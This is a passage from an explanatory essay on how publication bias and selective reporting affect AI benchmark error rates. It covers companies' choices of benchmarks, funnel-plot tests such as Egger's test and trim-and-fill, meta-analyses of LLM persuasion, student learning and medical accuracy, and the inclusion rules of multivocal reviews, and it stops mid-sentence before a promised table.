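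The second discrepancy is hard to explain as self-promotion, since Meta gave its competitor's model nearly twice the score that Anthropic did. Marie suspects differences in the benchmark version, tools, budgets or scoring. Marie sees nothing wrong with quoting a published score if the conditions match, but notes that a new model may benefit from the latest software and well-tuned settings while its rivals keep their older scores. A company that does this on every benchmark increases all its advantages, regardless of test size.

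Companies' intentions are harder to establish. After Llama 4's release, a Meta executive who has since left denied that the company had trained the model on test questions. That denial does not address LeCun's later remark that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. *The Benchmark Trap* treats the Llama 4 case as a warning sign but concedes that widespread deliberate misconduct is hard, if not impossible, to prove.

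### Good reasons to leave out a benchmark

A company may drop a benchmark because it has stopped being informative. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro. The best accuracy on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI examined the tasks that models often failed, about 27.6% of the benchmark, and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Those tasks make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, so a model near 81% had little room left to improve. Solutions had also leaked into training data. Examining only tasks that models often failed made OpenAI more likely to find tests that were too strict than tests that were too lenient, but the case for retiring the benchmark is strong either way.

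Companies don't apply this standard consistently. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published evidence contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of the benchmark's mentions in 2025 came after FutureHouse published this estimate. Since July is around the middle of the year, this shows that companies kept using the benchmark but doesn't show that its popularity grew.

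Other omissions result from limits on what models can do. A text-only model can't take MMMU, which includes images. Google could not compare its model with others on the longest version of a long-document test because the material did not fit in the other models' context windows. Cost also matters, but it depends more on the type of task than on the number of questions. Running SWE-bench Verified 15 times means 7,500 attempts at repairing software, each with many steps, whereas 14,000 multiple-choice questions need only short answers. Cost could therefore lead a company to omit a test that would count as small in a funnel plot.

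Even independent organisations select benchmarks for such reasons. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Epoch AI favours tests that cover economically valuable tasks, are widely used and still leave models room to improve. It also prefers the tests it runs itself to be easy to run.

These omissions can be related to both test size and result even when the company doesn't intend to mislead. MMLU, for example, is a large benchmark on which strong models now make few mistakes. Dropping it removes a low error rate from the top of a funnel plot of error rates, so the plot would seem to lack favourable results and the company's average error rate would look worse. Low error rates also leave little room for a lead, so dropping MMLU removes a small lead from a plot of differences between models and makes the company's average lead over its rivals look larger.

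## What the tests have found in academic studies

The fourth condition is that nothing other than publication bias links a study's result to its size. Reviewers have run funnel-plot tests on several collections of academic studies of AI. The small studies may use different models or tasks from the large ones, which could make a plot asymmetrical even without publication bias.

### Persuasion and learning

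*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 results from seven experimental studies, with 17,422 participants, that compared how well language models and people persuade others. The average difference was only 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour, and heterogeneity (I²) was 76%. Egger's test indicated asymmetry (p = 0.018), but trim-and-fill added no studies on either side.

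The researchers conclude that the risk of publication bias is low. Their funnel plot looked mostly symmetrical, except for one small study with a strongly positive result, in which GPT-4 adapted its arguments to the person it was talking to. They attribute the result of Egger's test to the small number of studies and the heterogeneity among them.

In this collection, sample size is linked to the model tested. The four GPT-4 results came from the four smallest samples, with 300 to 386 participants each. Two of the three largest samples, with 3,900 and 4,511 participants, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The GPT-4 results were on average 0.10 standard deviations more favourable than those for Claude models. That difference was not significant on its own, but it grew to 0.24 and became significant in an analysis that also accounted for the topic and form of conversation. The researchers warn that this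 analysis may fit noise because it has few results and many variables.

The plot would be lopsided if GPT-4 really was more persuasive in these experiments, even with every result published, but it would look much the same if researchers had withheld small studies in which the model did badly. The three Claude results are also the only ones from preprints, so model, sample size and type of publication overlap, and 12 results are too few to separate their effects. Some evidence is certainly missing, because four of the 11 studies that otherwise qualified lacked the necessary statistics, and their authors did not supply enough when asked.

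*A Meta-Analysis of LLM Effects on Students Across Qualification, Socialisation, and Subjectification* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers far more data, with 188 results from 133 peer-reviewed experiments comparing students who used a language model, usually ChatGPT, with students who did not. The table shows the average benefit in standard deviations, overall and by the number of students in the study.

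| Outcome | Results | Average benefit | Up to 50 students | 51–100 students | Over 100 students | Egger's test (p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and skills | 123 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.0003 |
| Communication and collaboration | 11 | 0.75 | 1.21 | 0.57 | 1.25 | 0.80 |
| Autonomy and motivation | 54 | 0.65 | 1.04 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.002 |

I² was between 81% and 88% for the three outcomes. Trim-and-fill added no studies to any of them, and Huang and colleagues conclude that the asymmetry does not threaten their main findings. They also calculated a "fail-safe N", the number of unpublished studies with no effect needed to make the average benefit non-significant. It was 4,583 for knowledge and skills and 872 for autonomy and motivation. With numbers this large, missing studies are unlikely to explain the whole benefit, but the true benefit could still be much smaller than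 the published average.

For autonomy and motivation, the benefit shrinks steadily as studies get larger, and the difference between the size groups is significant (p = 0.011). Huang and colleagues think the difference is real, because students' independence is easier to develop in small, highly structured programmes, but a preference for publishing good results would produce the same figures. Their explanation resembles the suggestion that experienced geriatricians made the smaller hospital-assessment trials more effective.

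For knowledge and skills, the three size groups hardly differ (p = 0.60), yet Egger's test found its strongest asymmetry here. The size groups are broad and may hide a trend. The asymmetry may also arise because the benefits are standardised mean differences, whose standard errors depend partly on the size of the benefit. In a study with 35 students in each group, a benefit of 0.75 has a standard error of 0.25, and a benefit of 2 has a standard error of 0.29. The confidence interval around the average implies that the true benefits vary with a standard deviation of roughly 0.6, so some very large ones are likely. These would sit lower on the plot than small benefits from equally large studies.

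### How the two methods can disagree

Both reviews found a significant result from Egger's test but treated trim-and-fill's estimate of zero missing studies as reassuring. That estimate, unlike Egger's test, depends on where the centre of the funnel plot lies.

The funnel's centre depends on how the studies are weighted. Both reviews used a random-effects model, which adds an estimate of the real variance between studies to each study's own variance before weighting. When the variance between studies is large, the weights become nearly equal and the centre moves towards the results of the small studies.

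Suppose three large evaluations, each with a standard error of 1 percentage point, give a new model leads of 2, 10 and 14 points over a competitor. Three small evaluations, each with a standard error of 2 points, give leads of 22, 26 and 31 points. Egger's test finds asymmetry (p = 0.04). The random-effects average is 17.4 points. The large evaluations are 15.4, 7.4 and 3.4 points below it, and the small ones are 4.6, 8.6 and 13.6 points above it. Because these distances are similar on both sides, the trim-and-fill estimators R0 and L0 both give zero missing studies.

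An ordinary inverse-variance average gives the small evaluations a quarter of the weight of the large ones, which puts the centre at 12.2 points. The L0 estimator then gives three missing studies, and filling them in lowers the average to 8.7. Trim-and-fill therefore makes either no correction to the same six results or a large one, depending on how the analyst weights them.

A single outlier can also make the methods disagree, which may have happened in the persuasion studies. An extreme result from a small study can tilt Egger's line, but trim-and-fill gives it the highest rank no matter how extreme it is. If it is the only high result farther from the pooled estimate than the most extreme low result, γ is 1 and R0 is zero.

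The estimate of zero missing studies is also imprecise. Huang and colleagues report a standard error of 6.3 studies for knowledge and skills, so the data are compatible with about a dozen missing studies. The standard error for autonomy and motivation is 4.2. Simulations have shown that trim-and-fill has little power to detect suppression when heterogeneity is large, so its estimate of zero is weak evidence against a significant Egger's test.

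### Accuracy in medicine

Some medical reviews measure accuracy itself, which is closer to the error rates in company reports. *Accuracy of Large Language Models in Answering Dental Examination Questions* includes 12 studies from 2023 and 27 from 2024, and its methods disagree in the opposite direction. Egger's test found no asymmetry (p = 0.56), and neither did Begg's test, which checks for a correlation between the ranks of the results and their variances (p = 0.31), but trim-and-fill added six studies. The adjusted average accuracy was 65.4%, very close to the original figure.

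The reviewers call this evidence mixed. Trim-and-fill added six studies, but that need not mean six are missing, because a skewed set of true accuracies can produce the same estimate. When the reviewers left out one study at a time, the average stayed between 64.1% and 65.7%. No single study therefore determines the average, but this check would not reveal a group of missing studies.

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of GPT-based differential diagnostic accuracy* covers 28 studies in which GPT models suggested diagnoses for radiology cases. The average accuracy was 54.75% (95% confidence interval about ±1 percentage point). Egger's test gave a p-value of 0.92, which the reviewers interpret as no substantial publication bias. Their funnel plot lists study names on its vertical axis instead of a measure of precision, so readers can't see whether small studies differ from large ones.

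I² was 98%, although the reviewers describe the heterogeneity as moderate. Cochran's Q, which measures total variation, was 1,207, when chance alone would give about 27. The results are therefore scattered about 6.7 times as widely as expected from their standard errors (the square root of 1,207/27). In the original version of Egger's test, this extra scatter makes the slope more uncertain by the same factor, so a trend would have to be nearly seven times as steep to reach significance as it would among studies that differ only by chance. A p-value of 0.92 in such a collection is weak evidence about whether there is publication bias.

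The choice between percentages and log odds probably matters less in these two reviews than it would for models with low error rates. The standard error of an accuracy score barely changes with accuracy when accuracy is near 50%. With 100 questions, it is 5.0 points at 50% accuracy, 4.8 points at 65% and 2.2 points at 95%.

Abd-alrazaq, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI in Predicting the Progression of Gestational Diabetes*, reviewed classifiers trained on patient data to predict which women with diabetes in pregnancy would later develop type 2 diabetes. They handled the scale more carefully, using a double-arcsine transformation, a variant of the arcsine scale, for accuracy. Only six studies reported usable accuracy figures. Egger's test was not significant for accuracy (p = 0.18) or for any of four other measures. The reviewers call their conclusions about publication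 bias provisional because each analysis had so few studies.

The reviewers also compared the best and worst models that each study reported. Average accuracy was 85% with the best models, which the main analysis used, and 79% with the worst. The average share of true cases that the models detected fell from 89% to 76%. Some of this gap reflects real differences between models. Still, choosing the best model instead of the worst lowered the average error rate from 21% to 15%, in a collection where Egger's test found no asymmetry. The reviewers could measure the gap only because the studies had published their weaker results.

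### Asymmetry when no scores are withheld

*Not-Just-Scaling Laws* found asymmetry that selective reporting of benchmark scores is unlikely to have caused. The paper estimated the effect of each of ten language-model features, such as how a model represents the position of a word in a text, on about six benchmarks. Its bias check used PET-PEESE, which first fits Egger's line and estimates the effect at a standard error of zero. If that estimate suggests a real effect, the method usually repeats the regression with the squared standard error.

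Egger's test gave a p-value below 0.05 for five of the ten features. The scores came from a public ranking or from the researchers' own runs with the same settings, so a developer could not have hidden a model's bad score on one of the benchmarks. The paper acknowledges that whole models could be missing, but another explanation is plausible.

Scores vary much more on some benchmarks than on others. Models' scores differ from the median by an average of 15.7 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but only 3.7 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A feature that shifted scores by the same fraction of this spread on both benchmarks would have an effect about four times as large on GSM8K, probably with a standard error about four times as large too. Effects would then grow with their standard errors, as in the first invented example of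 Egger's test, where every advantage was about the same number of standard errors. The paper has only six benchmarks per feature, too few to distinguish this pattern from real bias.

### Training and testing on the same small sample

A link between sample size and accuracy is stronger evidence of a problem in research on trained classifiers, because a properly trained classifier should do at least as well with more data. In *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024) studied classifiers that detect brain disorders from brain scans, speech or other data. In published studies of Alzheimer's disease and schizophrenia, reported accuracy falls as the number of participants rises.

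Saidi and colleagues model the accuracy that a team obtains from n participants as

y = A + αn^β + ζ/√n + e

A is the accuracy that classifiers would reach with unlimited data. Both α and β are negative, so the second term is a penalty for a small training set, and this penalty shrinks as n grows. The third term is the exaggeration from overfitting, when researchers keep adjusting a classifier to the data they also use to test it. The last term, e, is chance error with a standard deviation of c/√n. The team publishes only if y is above a threshold, which can be lower for larger studies.

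In one of their simulations (A = 0.78, α = −1.24, β = −0.76, ζ = 0.45, c = 0.5), published accuracy falls by 5 points as the sample grows from 50 to 1,000 participants, even though true accuracy rises by 5. With 50 participants, true accuracy is 72%, and overfitting raises the average reported accuracy to 78%. If teams publish only results above 78%, the published average is 84%. With 1,000 participants, true accuracy is 77%, and overfitting adds about 1 point. Chance error is then so small that a publication threshold of 75% excludes almost nothing, and the published average is 79%.

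An ordinary regression on the published results would reproduce the misleading decline. Saidi and colleagues use a truncated regression, which allows for the missing results below the threshold. If results have a mean μ and a standard deviation σ before selection, those above a threshold γ have an average of

μ + σ × φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z)), where z = (γ − μ)/σ

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of z. A similar formula gives the spread of the published results. The method fits A, α, β, ζ and c so that the predicted averages and spreads match the published ones at each sample size. The threshold is unknown, so the method uses the lowest accuracy published at neighbouring sample sizes in its place.

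This method worked well in simulations. In one, 20 teams chose variables using all the data, including the test data, and reported only accuracies above a threshold. The estimated curve was close to the true one.

The results on real studies are less conclusive. For brain scans, Saidi and colleagues compared their estimates of A with later, larger studies:

| Condition | Estimated limit (95% interval) | Accuracy in a larger study | Participants or scans in that study |
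|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 88% (84–96%) | 91% | 85,721 |
| Schizophrenia | 73% (70–81%) | 80% | 1,100 |
| Autism | 87% (80–93%) | 75% | 1,026 |

The first two accuracies fall within the intervals. For autism, Saidi and colleagues suggest that the larger study's classifier could be improved. The correction may instead have left the estimate too high, and nobody knows the true limit.

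The method does not apply to tests of a finished language model. In the brain studies, the number of participants affects both how well the researchers train the classifier and how precisely they test it. For a finished model, the number of questions affects only the precision of the test. Testing the model on 14,000 questions instead of 30 doesn't improve it, so the term αn^β disappears. Something like the overfitting term remains if a developer chooses among prompts or variants by their scores on the test, as in the best-of-ten example.

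Saidi and colleagues expect accuracy not to fall as the training sample grows, so they have reason for suspicion when it does. A reviewer comparing finished models has no learning curve to rely on, and accuracy can rise or fall with the size of the test simply because large and small tests contain different questions. Saidi and colleagues' method also assumes that one curve describes the average classifier in a field. Language models of very different ability don't share a single A, so a reviewer using truncated regression could mistake the differences between them for the effect of a publication threshold.

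### Older models and harder tasks

The age of the models is an obvious source of such differences. *Frontier Lag* compares the best model in each paper with the best model available when the researchers ran their tests, using an index that combines many benchmarks. Across 12,668 papers, the median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later and larger Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about 4 points a year. Most test dates are estimates based on publication dates, and among 746 papers that stated the date, the median gap was only 3.5 points. But the main model was very old, GPT-3.5 or earlier, in 9% of papers from 2025 and 5% of those from early 2026.

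Model age also varies with the type of study. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* measures how long each study's most recent model had been out when the study appeared. The average rose from about four months in early 2023 to 18 months in mid-2026. The median was 21 months for randomised trials and three months for preprints. Slow research does not seem to be the main reason. Among the randomised trials, 62% tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16% of the preprints.

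These differences can look like publication bias if model age is related to test size. For example, researchers who typed questions into a chat window by hand in 2023 may have used fewer questions than those who later automated the process, though this is an assumption.

In a licensing-exam study in the review by Nouri and colleagues, GPT-3.5 got 42% of the questions wrong and GPT-4 got 14% wrong. These rates show how much funnel-plot asymmetry could arise when small and large studies test different mixes of models. Suppose ten small studies use 100 questions each and ten large studies use 2,500 each. Eight of the small studies and one of the large ones test GPT-3.5, and the rest test GPT-4. If each study finds exactly these error rates, the average is 36.4% in the small studies and 16.8% in the large ones. Even with all 20 studies in the plot, a version of Egger's test that uses 1/√n in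 place of the standard error gives a p-value of about 0.08, below the usual threshold of 0.1. If the analyst also allows for heterogeneity in the weights, the p-value is below 0.001.

The plot appears to lack small studies with low error rates, so a reviewer might conclude that academics had withheld successes to publish striking failures. Companies that hide bad results would be expected to produce the opposite trend, so the two trends could cancel out in a combined plot. If the small studies tested the newer models instead, their error rates would be lower, and the plot would look as if someone had withheld failures.

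*Frontier Lag* also tested whether papers with negative conclusions used models further behind the best available, but did not confirm that they did. However, a paper's conclusion is a cruder measure than its error rate, because researchers can call the same error rate encouraging or alarming.

Task difficulty can have the same effect as model age when small benchmarks are harder than large ones. The average error rate was 28% in the review of licensing exams, about 35% for dental exams and about 45% for radiology cases. The models and dates also differ, so these figures do not isolate the effect of difficulty. Age and difficulty can also offset each other. If researchers give newer models smaller, harder tests, the error rates may stay level and the plot may look symmetrical, even though the studies differ in both respects.

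A reviewer could adjust Egger's regression for the model's release date and the type of task, as Chen did for other characteristics, but papers often omit the necessary data. Among the medical studies that named a model, 68% gave a version or other identifying details, but only half of the randomised trials did. According to *Frontier Lag*, 18% of the papers with available full text stated when the researchers ran the evaluation.

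Splitting the collection by model avoids the need for a regression, but it can leave fewer than the recommended ten studies in each plot. A reviewer's rules for including studies can also affect how old the tested models are. For example, *Performance of ChatGPT and Large Language Models on Medical Licensing Exams Worldwide* excluded preprints, which in medicine tend to test newer models than other studies do.

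## What a multivocal review's inclusion criteria do to the test

The fifth condition is that the reviewer's selection of sources does not depend on the sources' results. A multivocal review is a systematic review that combines academic papers with grey literature, which is material published outside peer-reviewed journals and conferences, such as company reports. Nobody can read every web page that mentions a language model's error rate, so the reviewer needs rules for finding and accepting sources. Even rules that don't refer to results can break the condition if the sources they favour tend to have lower or higher error rates than the ones they exclude.

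In medicine, including grey literature tends to make a review less optimistic. A 2007 Cochrane review by Hopewell and colleagues found that published trials showed treatment effects about 9% larger, on average, than grey literature trials. The grey trials also tended to be smaller, so adding them helps fill the gap at the bottom of the funnel plot. Grey literature on language models could make a review more optimistic, because much of it comes from companies reporting on their own products. Some of these reports use benchmarks of several thousand questions, which would place them near the top of the plot.

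### Guidelines for finding and judging sources

Software engineering practitioners publish much of what they know in blogs, white papers and talks, and the field's best-known guidelines for multivocal reviews reflect this. In *Guidelines for including grey literature and conducting multivocal literature reviews* (2017; final journal version 2019), Garousi, Felderer and Mäntylä recommend using general search engines and specialised websites, following links between sources, and asking people directly.

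A web search can return more than anyone can read. When Garousi and Mäntylä reviewed advice on which software tests to automate, Google returned 1,330,000 hits. The guidelines therefore let reviewers stop at one of three points: when new sources add no new concepts ("theoretical saturation"), after a fixed number of top hits, or when no evidence is left to extract.

Garousi and Mäntylä read the first 100 hits and continued only if the last page still contained relevant results. Two earlier reviews, one on technical debt (the extra work that shortcuts in software cause later) and one on testing iPhone apps, used the first 50 Google hits. A third, a 2016 review of DevOps (an approach that combines software development with day-to-day operation), used the first 230 because most of the later hits were job advertisements.

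The guidelines sort grey literature into three tiers by how much control the outlet has over its content and how credible it is. The top tier contains books, magazines, government reports and white papers. The middle tier contains news articles, annual reports, presentations, videos and question-and-answer sites, and the bottom tier contains blogs, emails and tweets.

The tier contributes up to one point to a 20-point quality checklist. Four points depend on the authority of the producer, six on the method and four on objectivity, including one for having no vested interest. The rest cover the date, links to related work, novelty and impact. Garousi and colleagues give a score above 10 as an example of a threshold for accepting a source. They gave five randomly chosen sources from the test-automation review between 12 and 19 points, so all five would pass. All five, including a white paper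 from a consulting company, also received the point for having no vested interest.

A company's technical report on its own language model would probably pass easily. It comes from a well-known organisation with expert staff and usually has a clear aim, method and date. It would lose one point for the company's vested interest, but even a report that lost all four points for objectivity could still score 16.

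Garousi and colleagues saw little scope for meta-analysis of grey literature because practitioners' reports were seldom accurate enough, surveys often omitted standard deviations, and controlled experiments were almost absent. But company reports on language models contain many measured error rates on named benchmarks. A checklist designed mainly for experience and opinion filters these figures poorly because it has no item on whether the producer ran other tests and did not report them.

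### Objections to a broad definition

Kitchenham, Madeyski and Budgen, in *How Should Software Engineering Secondary Studies Include Grey Material?*, argue that what kind of study something is matters more than where it appears. A systematic review combines primary studies, which are full reports of an investigation's questions, methods, results and limitations. Technical reports, white papers and preprints can qualify if they describe a rigorous evaluation and are likely to remain available. Kitchenham and colleagues think most blogs and social media posts do not qualify, and would analyse them more like interviews.

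By this standard, a company's technical report could count as a primary study, but a release announcement that lists scores in a table without describing the method could not. A table of competitors' scores copied from other announcements would not qualify either, because it reports no new investigation.

Kitchenham and colleagues also point out that bloggers may be managers, consultants or tool vendors with undeclared interests. Bloggers often omit the origin of their material, so several sources may repeat one piece of evidence. In the test-automation review, for example, Garousi and Mäntylä found similar graphs of the return on investment in two sources.

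Web pages can also disappear. In May 2021, Kitchenham and Madeyski could open only 19 of the 46 web articles and white papers that the test-automation review cited. They recovered 15 of the other 27, mostly through the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. A company can edit or remove a page about an old model, so two reviewers who follow the same rules a year apart may get different funnel plots.

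The two sides disagree mainly about blogs, and both would admit a well-documented company evaluation. *What Evidence We Would Miss If We Do Not Use Grey Literature?* (Kamei, Pinto and colleagues, 2021) examined nine multivocal reviews that followed the guidelines and found that grey literature made up between 21.7% and 90.9% of their sources. Tool vendors produced some of it. Some of the variation reflects the reviews' topics, but the wide range shows that the guidelines do little to determine the balance between company and academic sources.

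### A review of ChatGPT's error rates

*Why you shouldn't fully trust ChatGPT* (Garousi, 2025) is a multivocal review of error rates. It covers versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so its figures are now of historical interest, but its method shows what kind of data a funnel-plot test would have to use.

Garousi searched academic databases, a preprint archive, OpenAI's blog, company evaluations, benchmark competitions and technology news for documents published up to March 2025. To qualify, a source had to measure ChatGPT's performance in a particular field. Garousi excluded opinion pieces without measurements, and also excluded studies of other companies' models unless they clearly compared them with ChatGPT. The methods section gives no stopping rule or quality checklist, and the reference list does not include the guidelines Garousi had co-written.

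Garousi converted reported accuracies to error rates, which is correct when accuracy is the share of right answers, but the review also converts other kinds of score. A grade between B and B− on a business-school exam becomes an error rate of 15–20%, and 31 points out of 100 on an economics exam becomes 69%. Exam points are not separate questions of equal value, so neither conversion gives a number of test items. Several software engineering figures are only estimated ranges, such as 5–15% for drafting requirements.

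The review displays the error rates in two sets of boxplots, one by field and one by stage of software development. Boxplots show the median and spread of the results but weight every result equally, regardless of precision. The review reports neither standard errors nor numbers of test items, so drawing a funnel plot would require going back to the original studies.

Garousi lists publication bias as a limitation because major successes and notable failures are more likely to be published than routine performance. The review does not test for this bias, and a funnel plot might miss selection in both directions.

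### Looking for the original figures

The reference list makes it hard to recover the missing information. Its 32 entries cover only 26 different works, because six appear twice. Checks of four of these works found two probable original studies, both with authors and titles that differ from those listed.

The review reports an accuracy of about 72% for GPT-3.5 in clinical decisions and about 77% for GPT-4 in final diagnoses, and presents the difference as an improvement. Both figures match those in *Assessing the Utility of ChatGPT Throughout the Entire Clinical Workflow* (Rao, Pang and colleagues, 2023), which tested only one version of ChatGPT, from January 2023. That version scored 71.7% over all the questions and 76.9% on those that asked for a final diagnosis. If this is the original study, the apparent gain from GPT-4 is a difference between one model's scores on different sets of questions.

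Even in the original study, the number of test items is not obvious. Rao and colleagues used 36 invented patient cases. With n = 36, the usual formula gives the overall accuracy a standard error of 7.5 percentage points. Their published confidence interval, from 69.3% to 74.1%, implies a standard error of only 1.2 points, because each case contains many separate decisions. Which figure is used changes the result's weight in a meta-analysis by a factor of almost 40. Decisions about the same patient are probably related, so the most suitable standard error may lie between the two.

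The review also states that GPT-3.5 gave incorrect or partially incorrect answers to 52% of questions from Stack Overflow, a website for programmers. This matches the source. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Kou and colleagues, 2023) examined answers to 517 questions and found incorrect information in 52%. The standard error is 2.2 percentage points. The review later calls the same answers incorrect, which is a stricter judgement, since an answer with one false statement might still solve the programmer's problem. It also reports the figure under both computer science and coding, so anyone combining the two sets of results would count the study twice.

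The review reports a median score "equivalent to 66.7% correctness" for interpreting urea and creatinine tests, which measure kidney function. The closest match is *Response accuracy of ChatGPT 3.5 Copilot and Gemini* (Kaftan, Hussain and Naser, 2024), but that figure does not appear in its results. In that study, three experts rated answers about ten simulated patients from 1 to 5. ChatGPT's median rating was 4 when it was given only the kidney tests and 2 when it was given all the laboratory data. A rating of 4 is 80% of the maximum, or 75% if the lowest rating counts as zero. Neither percentage is a share of correct answers, so the standard error formula does not apply.

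Two other figures remain unmatched. The review cites a paper on software testing for an estimated error rate of 10–30%. The closest title found in a search was *ChatGPT and Software Testing Education* (2023), in which ChatGPT gave correct or partially correct answers to 55.6% of questions. At least 44.4% were therefore wrong, well above the range, and answering course questions is a different task from writing tests. The review's highest medical error rate, 83% for rare diseases, has the same citation as the figures that match Rao and colleagues. Their least accurate case had an overall error rate of 44%, so the 83% probably comes from another study, which a brief search did not identify.

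The rest of the reference list may be more accurate. But these examples show that to correct a collection, a reviewer has to establish not only the sample size but also which model was tested, what counted as an error and whether two figures come from the same answers.

### What each criterion admits and removes

Requiring a number, as Garousi did, excludes announcements that describe a model's abilities only in words. If companies give figures for their successes and use vaguer language elsewhere, whether an announcement is excluded depends on its results. The requirement also admits letter grades and median ratings, which don't belong in a funnel plot.

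A funnel plot requires the number of test items as well as the error rate. If a report omits that number, a reviewer can look it up for a well-known benchmark, but usually not for a test that academics wrote for one paper. Requiring it may therefore exclude more academic results than company results and lower the average error rate, even though no result is excluded because of its error rate.

Scoring sources for authority favours large companies and universities over individuals, including individuals who check a company's claims. For example, Alejandro Cuadron reported a much lower score for OpenAI's o1 on SWE-bench Verified than OpenAI did, in a blog post about rankings. A strict quality threshold could exclude the post and keep OpenAI's figure. Garousi and colleagues scored five sources. A minimum of 16 points would have removed a blog post, a video and a student thesis, and kept two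 white papers, including the one from the consulting company.

Some of the other checklist points depend more directly on a source's results. Two points are for novelty: one for adding something unique and one for strengthening or refuting a current position. Another point depends on citations, links, shares and comments. A record-low error rate or a spectacular failure would earn these points more easily than an unremarkable result, so a reviewer who applied the checklist strictly could introduce the bias that the funnel plot is supposed to detect.

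A source with a conflict of interest loses one point on the checklist, but a reviewer could exclude it instead. That would remove every company's reports on its own models, and the funnel plot could no longer show anything about selective reporting by companies. If the rule also covered research on competitors, it would remove Singh and colleagues' evidence of private testing on Chatbot Arena, since most of them worked at Cohere.

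If a review limits the number of search hits, the search engine's ranking determines which sources are included, and that ranking depends partly on how many other pages link to a source. An announcement of a record score probably attracts more links than a report of an average one, so a limit of 50 hits may favour low error rates from well-known companies. A reviewer could check this by comparing the first 50 hits with the next 180. Stopping at saturation is worse for a test of publication bias, because the reviewer stops when new error rates resemble the earlier ones, and so the results affect when the search ends. The rule makes sense when the aim is to compile a list of concepts.

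Counting each repetition of a figure as a separate result gives extra weight to the figures people quote most. For example, *Benefits, limits, and risks of ChatGPT in medicine* repeats another study's figure of 71.7% accuracy over 36 cases. Garousi's review accepts documents that "reported or evaluated" ChatGPT's performance, which could include both this article and the original study. Company scores are repeated more widely, in news stories and competitors' comparison tables.

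The guidelines by Garousi and colleagues describe an earlier review that sensibly treated a peer-reviewed paper as the main source and a grey document as a supplement when both covered the same study. A reviewer of language-model error rates would also have to match results by model, benchmark and test conditions, because one report can contain dozens of error rates and only some may appear elsewhere.

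### Academic papers and company reports in one plot

Suppose a review includes both academic papers and company reports, and the true error rate is 20%. Six academic papers each use 100 questions and find an error rate of exactly 20%. Six company reports each use 2,000 questions and give an error rate of 12%, because the companies have published results only for benchmarks on which their models do well.

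The standard error is 4 percentage points for each academic paper and 0.73 for each company report. An inverse-variance average therefore gives a company report about 30 times the weight of an academic paper. The combined error rate is 12.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.7% to 12.8%. This estimate is precise but far from the true rate. A boxplot would at least show that the results range from 12% to 20%.

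With 12 studies of very different precision, this collection passes two of the basic checks for Egger's test. The regression line runs through both groups:

slope = (20 − 12) / (4 − 0.73) = 2.44

error rate at a standard error of zero = 12 − 2.44 × 0.73 = 10.2%

The slope is 4.8 times its standard error, so the asymmetry is highly significant. But the "corrected" error rate of 10.2% is further from 20% than the ordinary average is. The correction is based on the assumption that large studies are closer to the truth, so it moves the estimate away from the small ones, but the large studies in this collection are biased. Replacing the standard error with 1/√n, as Hunter and colleagues' advice would suggest, gives 9.7%.

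The usual interpretation is also misleading. The small studies have higher error rates than the large ones, so they look less favourable, and the 2011 recommendations treat this pattern as unlikely to come from publication bias. A reviewer who followed this rule would wrongly dismiss publication bias, which arose here because the companies withheld results from large tests.

Trim-and-fill doesn't help either. If the reviewer looks for missing high error rates, which the companies withheld, both R0 and L0 estimate that none are missing. If the software chooses the side from Egger's regression, it looks for missing low error rates instead. R0 then adds five invented studies with error rates of about 4%, which lowers the average to 12.0%.

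The result depends on who used the larger tests. If the companies had used 100 questions and the academics 2,000, with the same error rates as before, the average would be 19.4%, close to the truth. The small studies would look more favourable, so the reviewer would correctly suspect publication bias. Correcting with Egger's line would overshoot, giving 23.0%. The companies select results in the same way in both versions, but the usual rule leads to opposite conclusions.

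Small changes to the inclusion criteria can matter more than the choice of test. If a reviewer adds one company report to the six academic papers, the average error rate falls from 20% to 13.3%. Garousi and colleagues suggest that less rigorous sources could receive less weight, but halving the weight of all six company reports raises the average only from 12.3% to 12.5%.

In this example, duplicates affect the test more than they affect the average. Suppose the reviewer counts every academic paper twice, once as a preprint and once as a journal article. The average rises by only a quarter of a point, but the slope grows from 4.8 to 6.7 times its standard error without any new evidence.

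### Source type as a regression variable

A reviewer can add the type of source to Egger's regression:

y = b + a × SE + c × company

Here "company" is 1 for a company report and 0 for an academic paper, so c is the difference between the two types of source after allowing for precision.

Reviewers have good reason to record who produced a result. Kitchenham and colleagues cite an analysis of methods for predicting software faults whose results depended much more on the research group than on the method. They also describe a meta-analysis of a technique for inspecting software documents. Studies that involved the original investigator or used the original materials tended to favour the technique, while the others tended not to.

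In the invented collection, however, the regression cannot separate a from c. All the academic papers share one standard error and all the company reports share another, so many combinations of a and c fit the results equally well. If the reviewer leaves out the standard error and uses only the source type, c is −8, the correct difference between the groups.

To estimate the effects of both study size and source, the reviewer needs some large academic studies and some small company tests. Suppose two of the academic papers use 2,000 questions and two of the company reports use 100, with error rates still at 20% for academic papers and 12% for company reports. The full regression then gives a slope of zero and a company difference of −8 points, correctly showing that the results differ by source and not by size.

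The regression does not show why the company and academic error rates differ. The companies may have withheld bad results, but they may also have tested newer models, used easier questions or allowed more attempts at each one. Or the academics may have published only the more striking failures. These explanations can all produce the same 12 results, but they require different corrections. If the companies selected their results, the best estimate is 20%, and if the academics did, it is 12%. If the two groups tested different models, both figures may be correct and there is no single error rate to estimate.

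Adding the model's release date and task type to the regression would help little here. Twelve results are too few to estimate the effects of several extra variables, and companies may have tested almost all the newest models. Separate regressions for each source type would have only six results each.

The reviewer might instead exclude the company reports because of their conflict of interest. The results for each choice of sources, with the original test sizes, are as follows:

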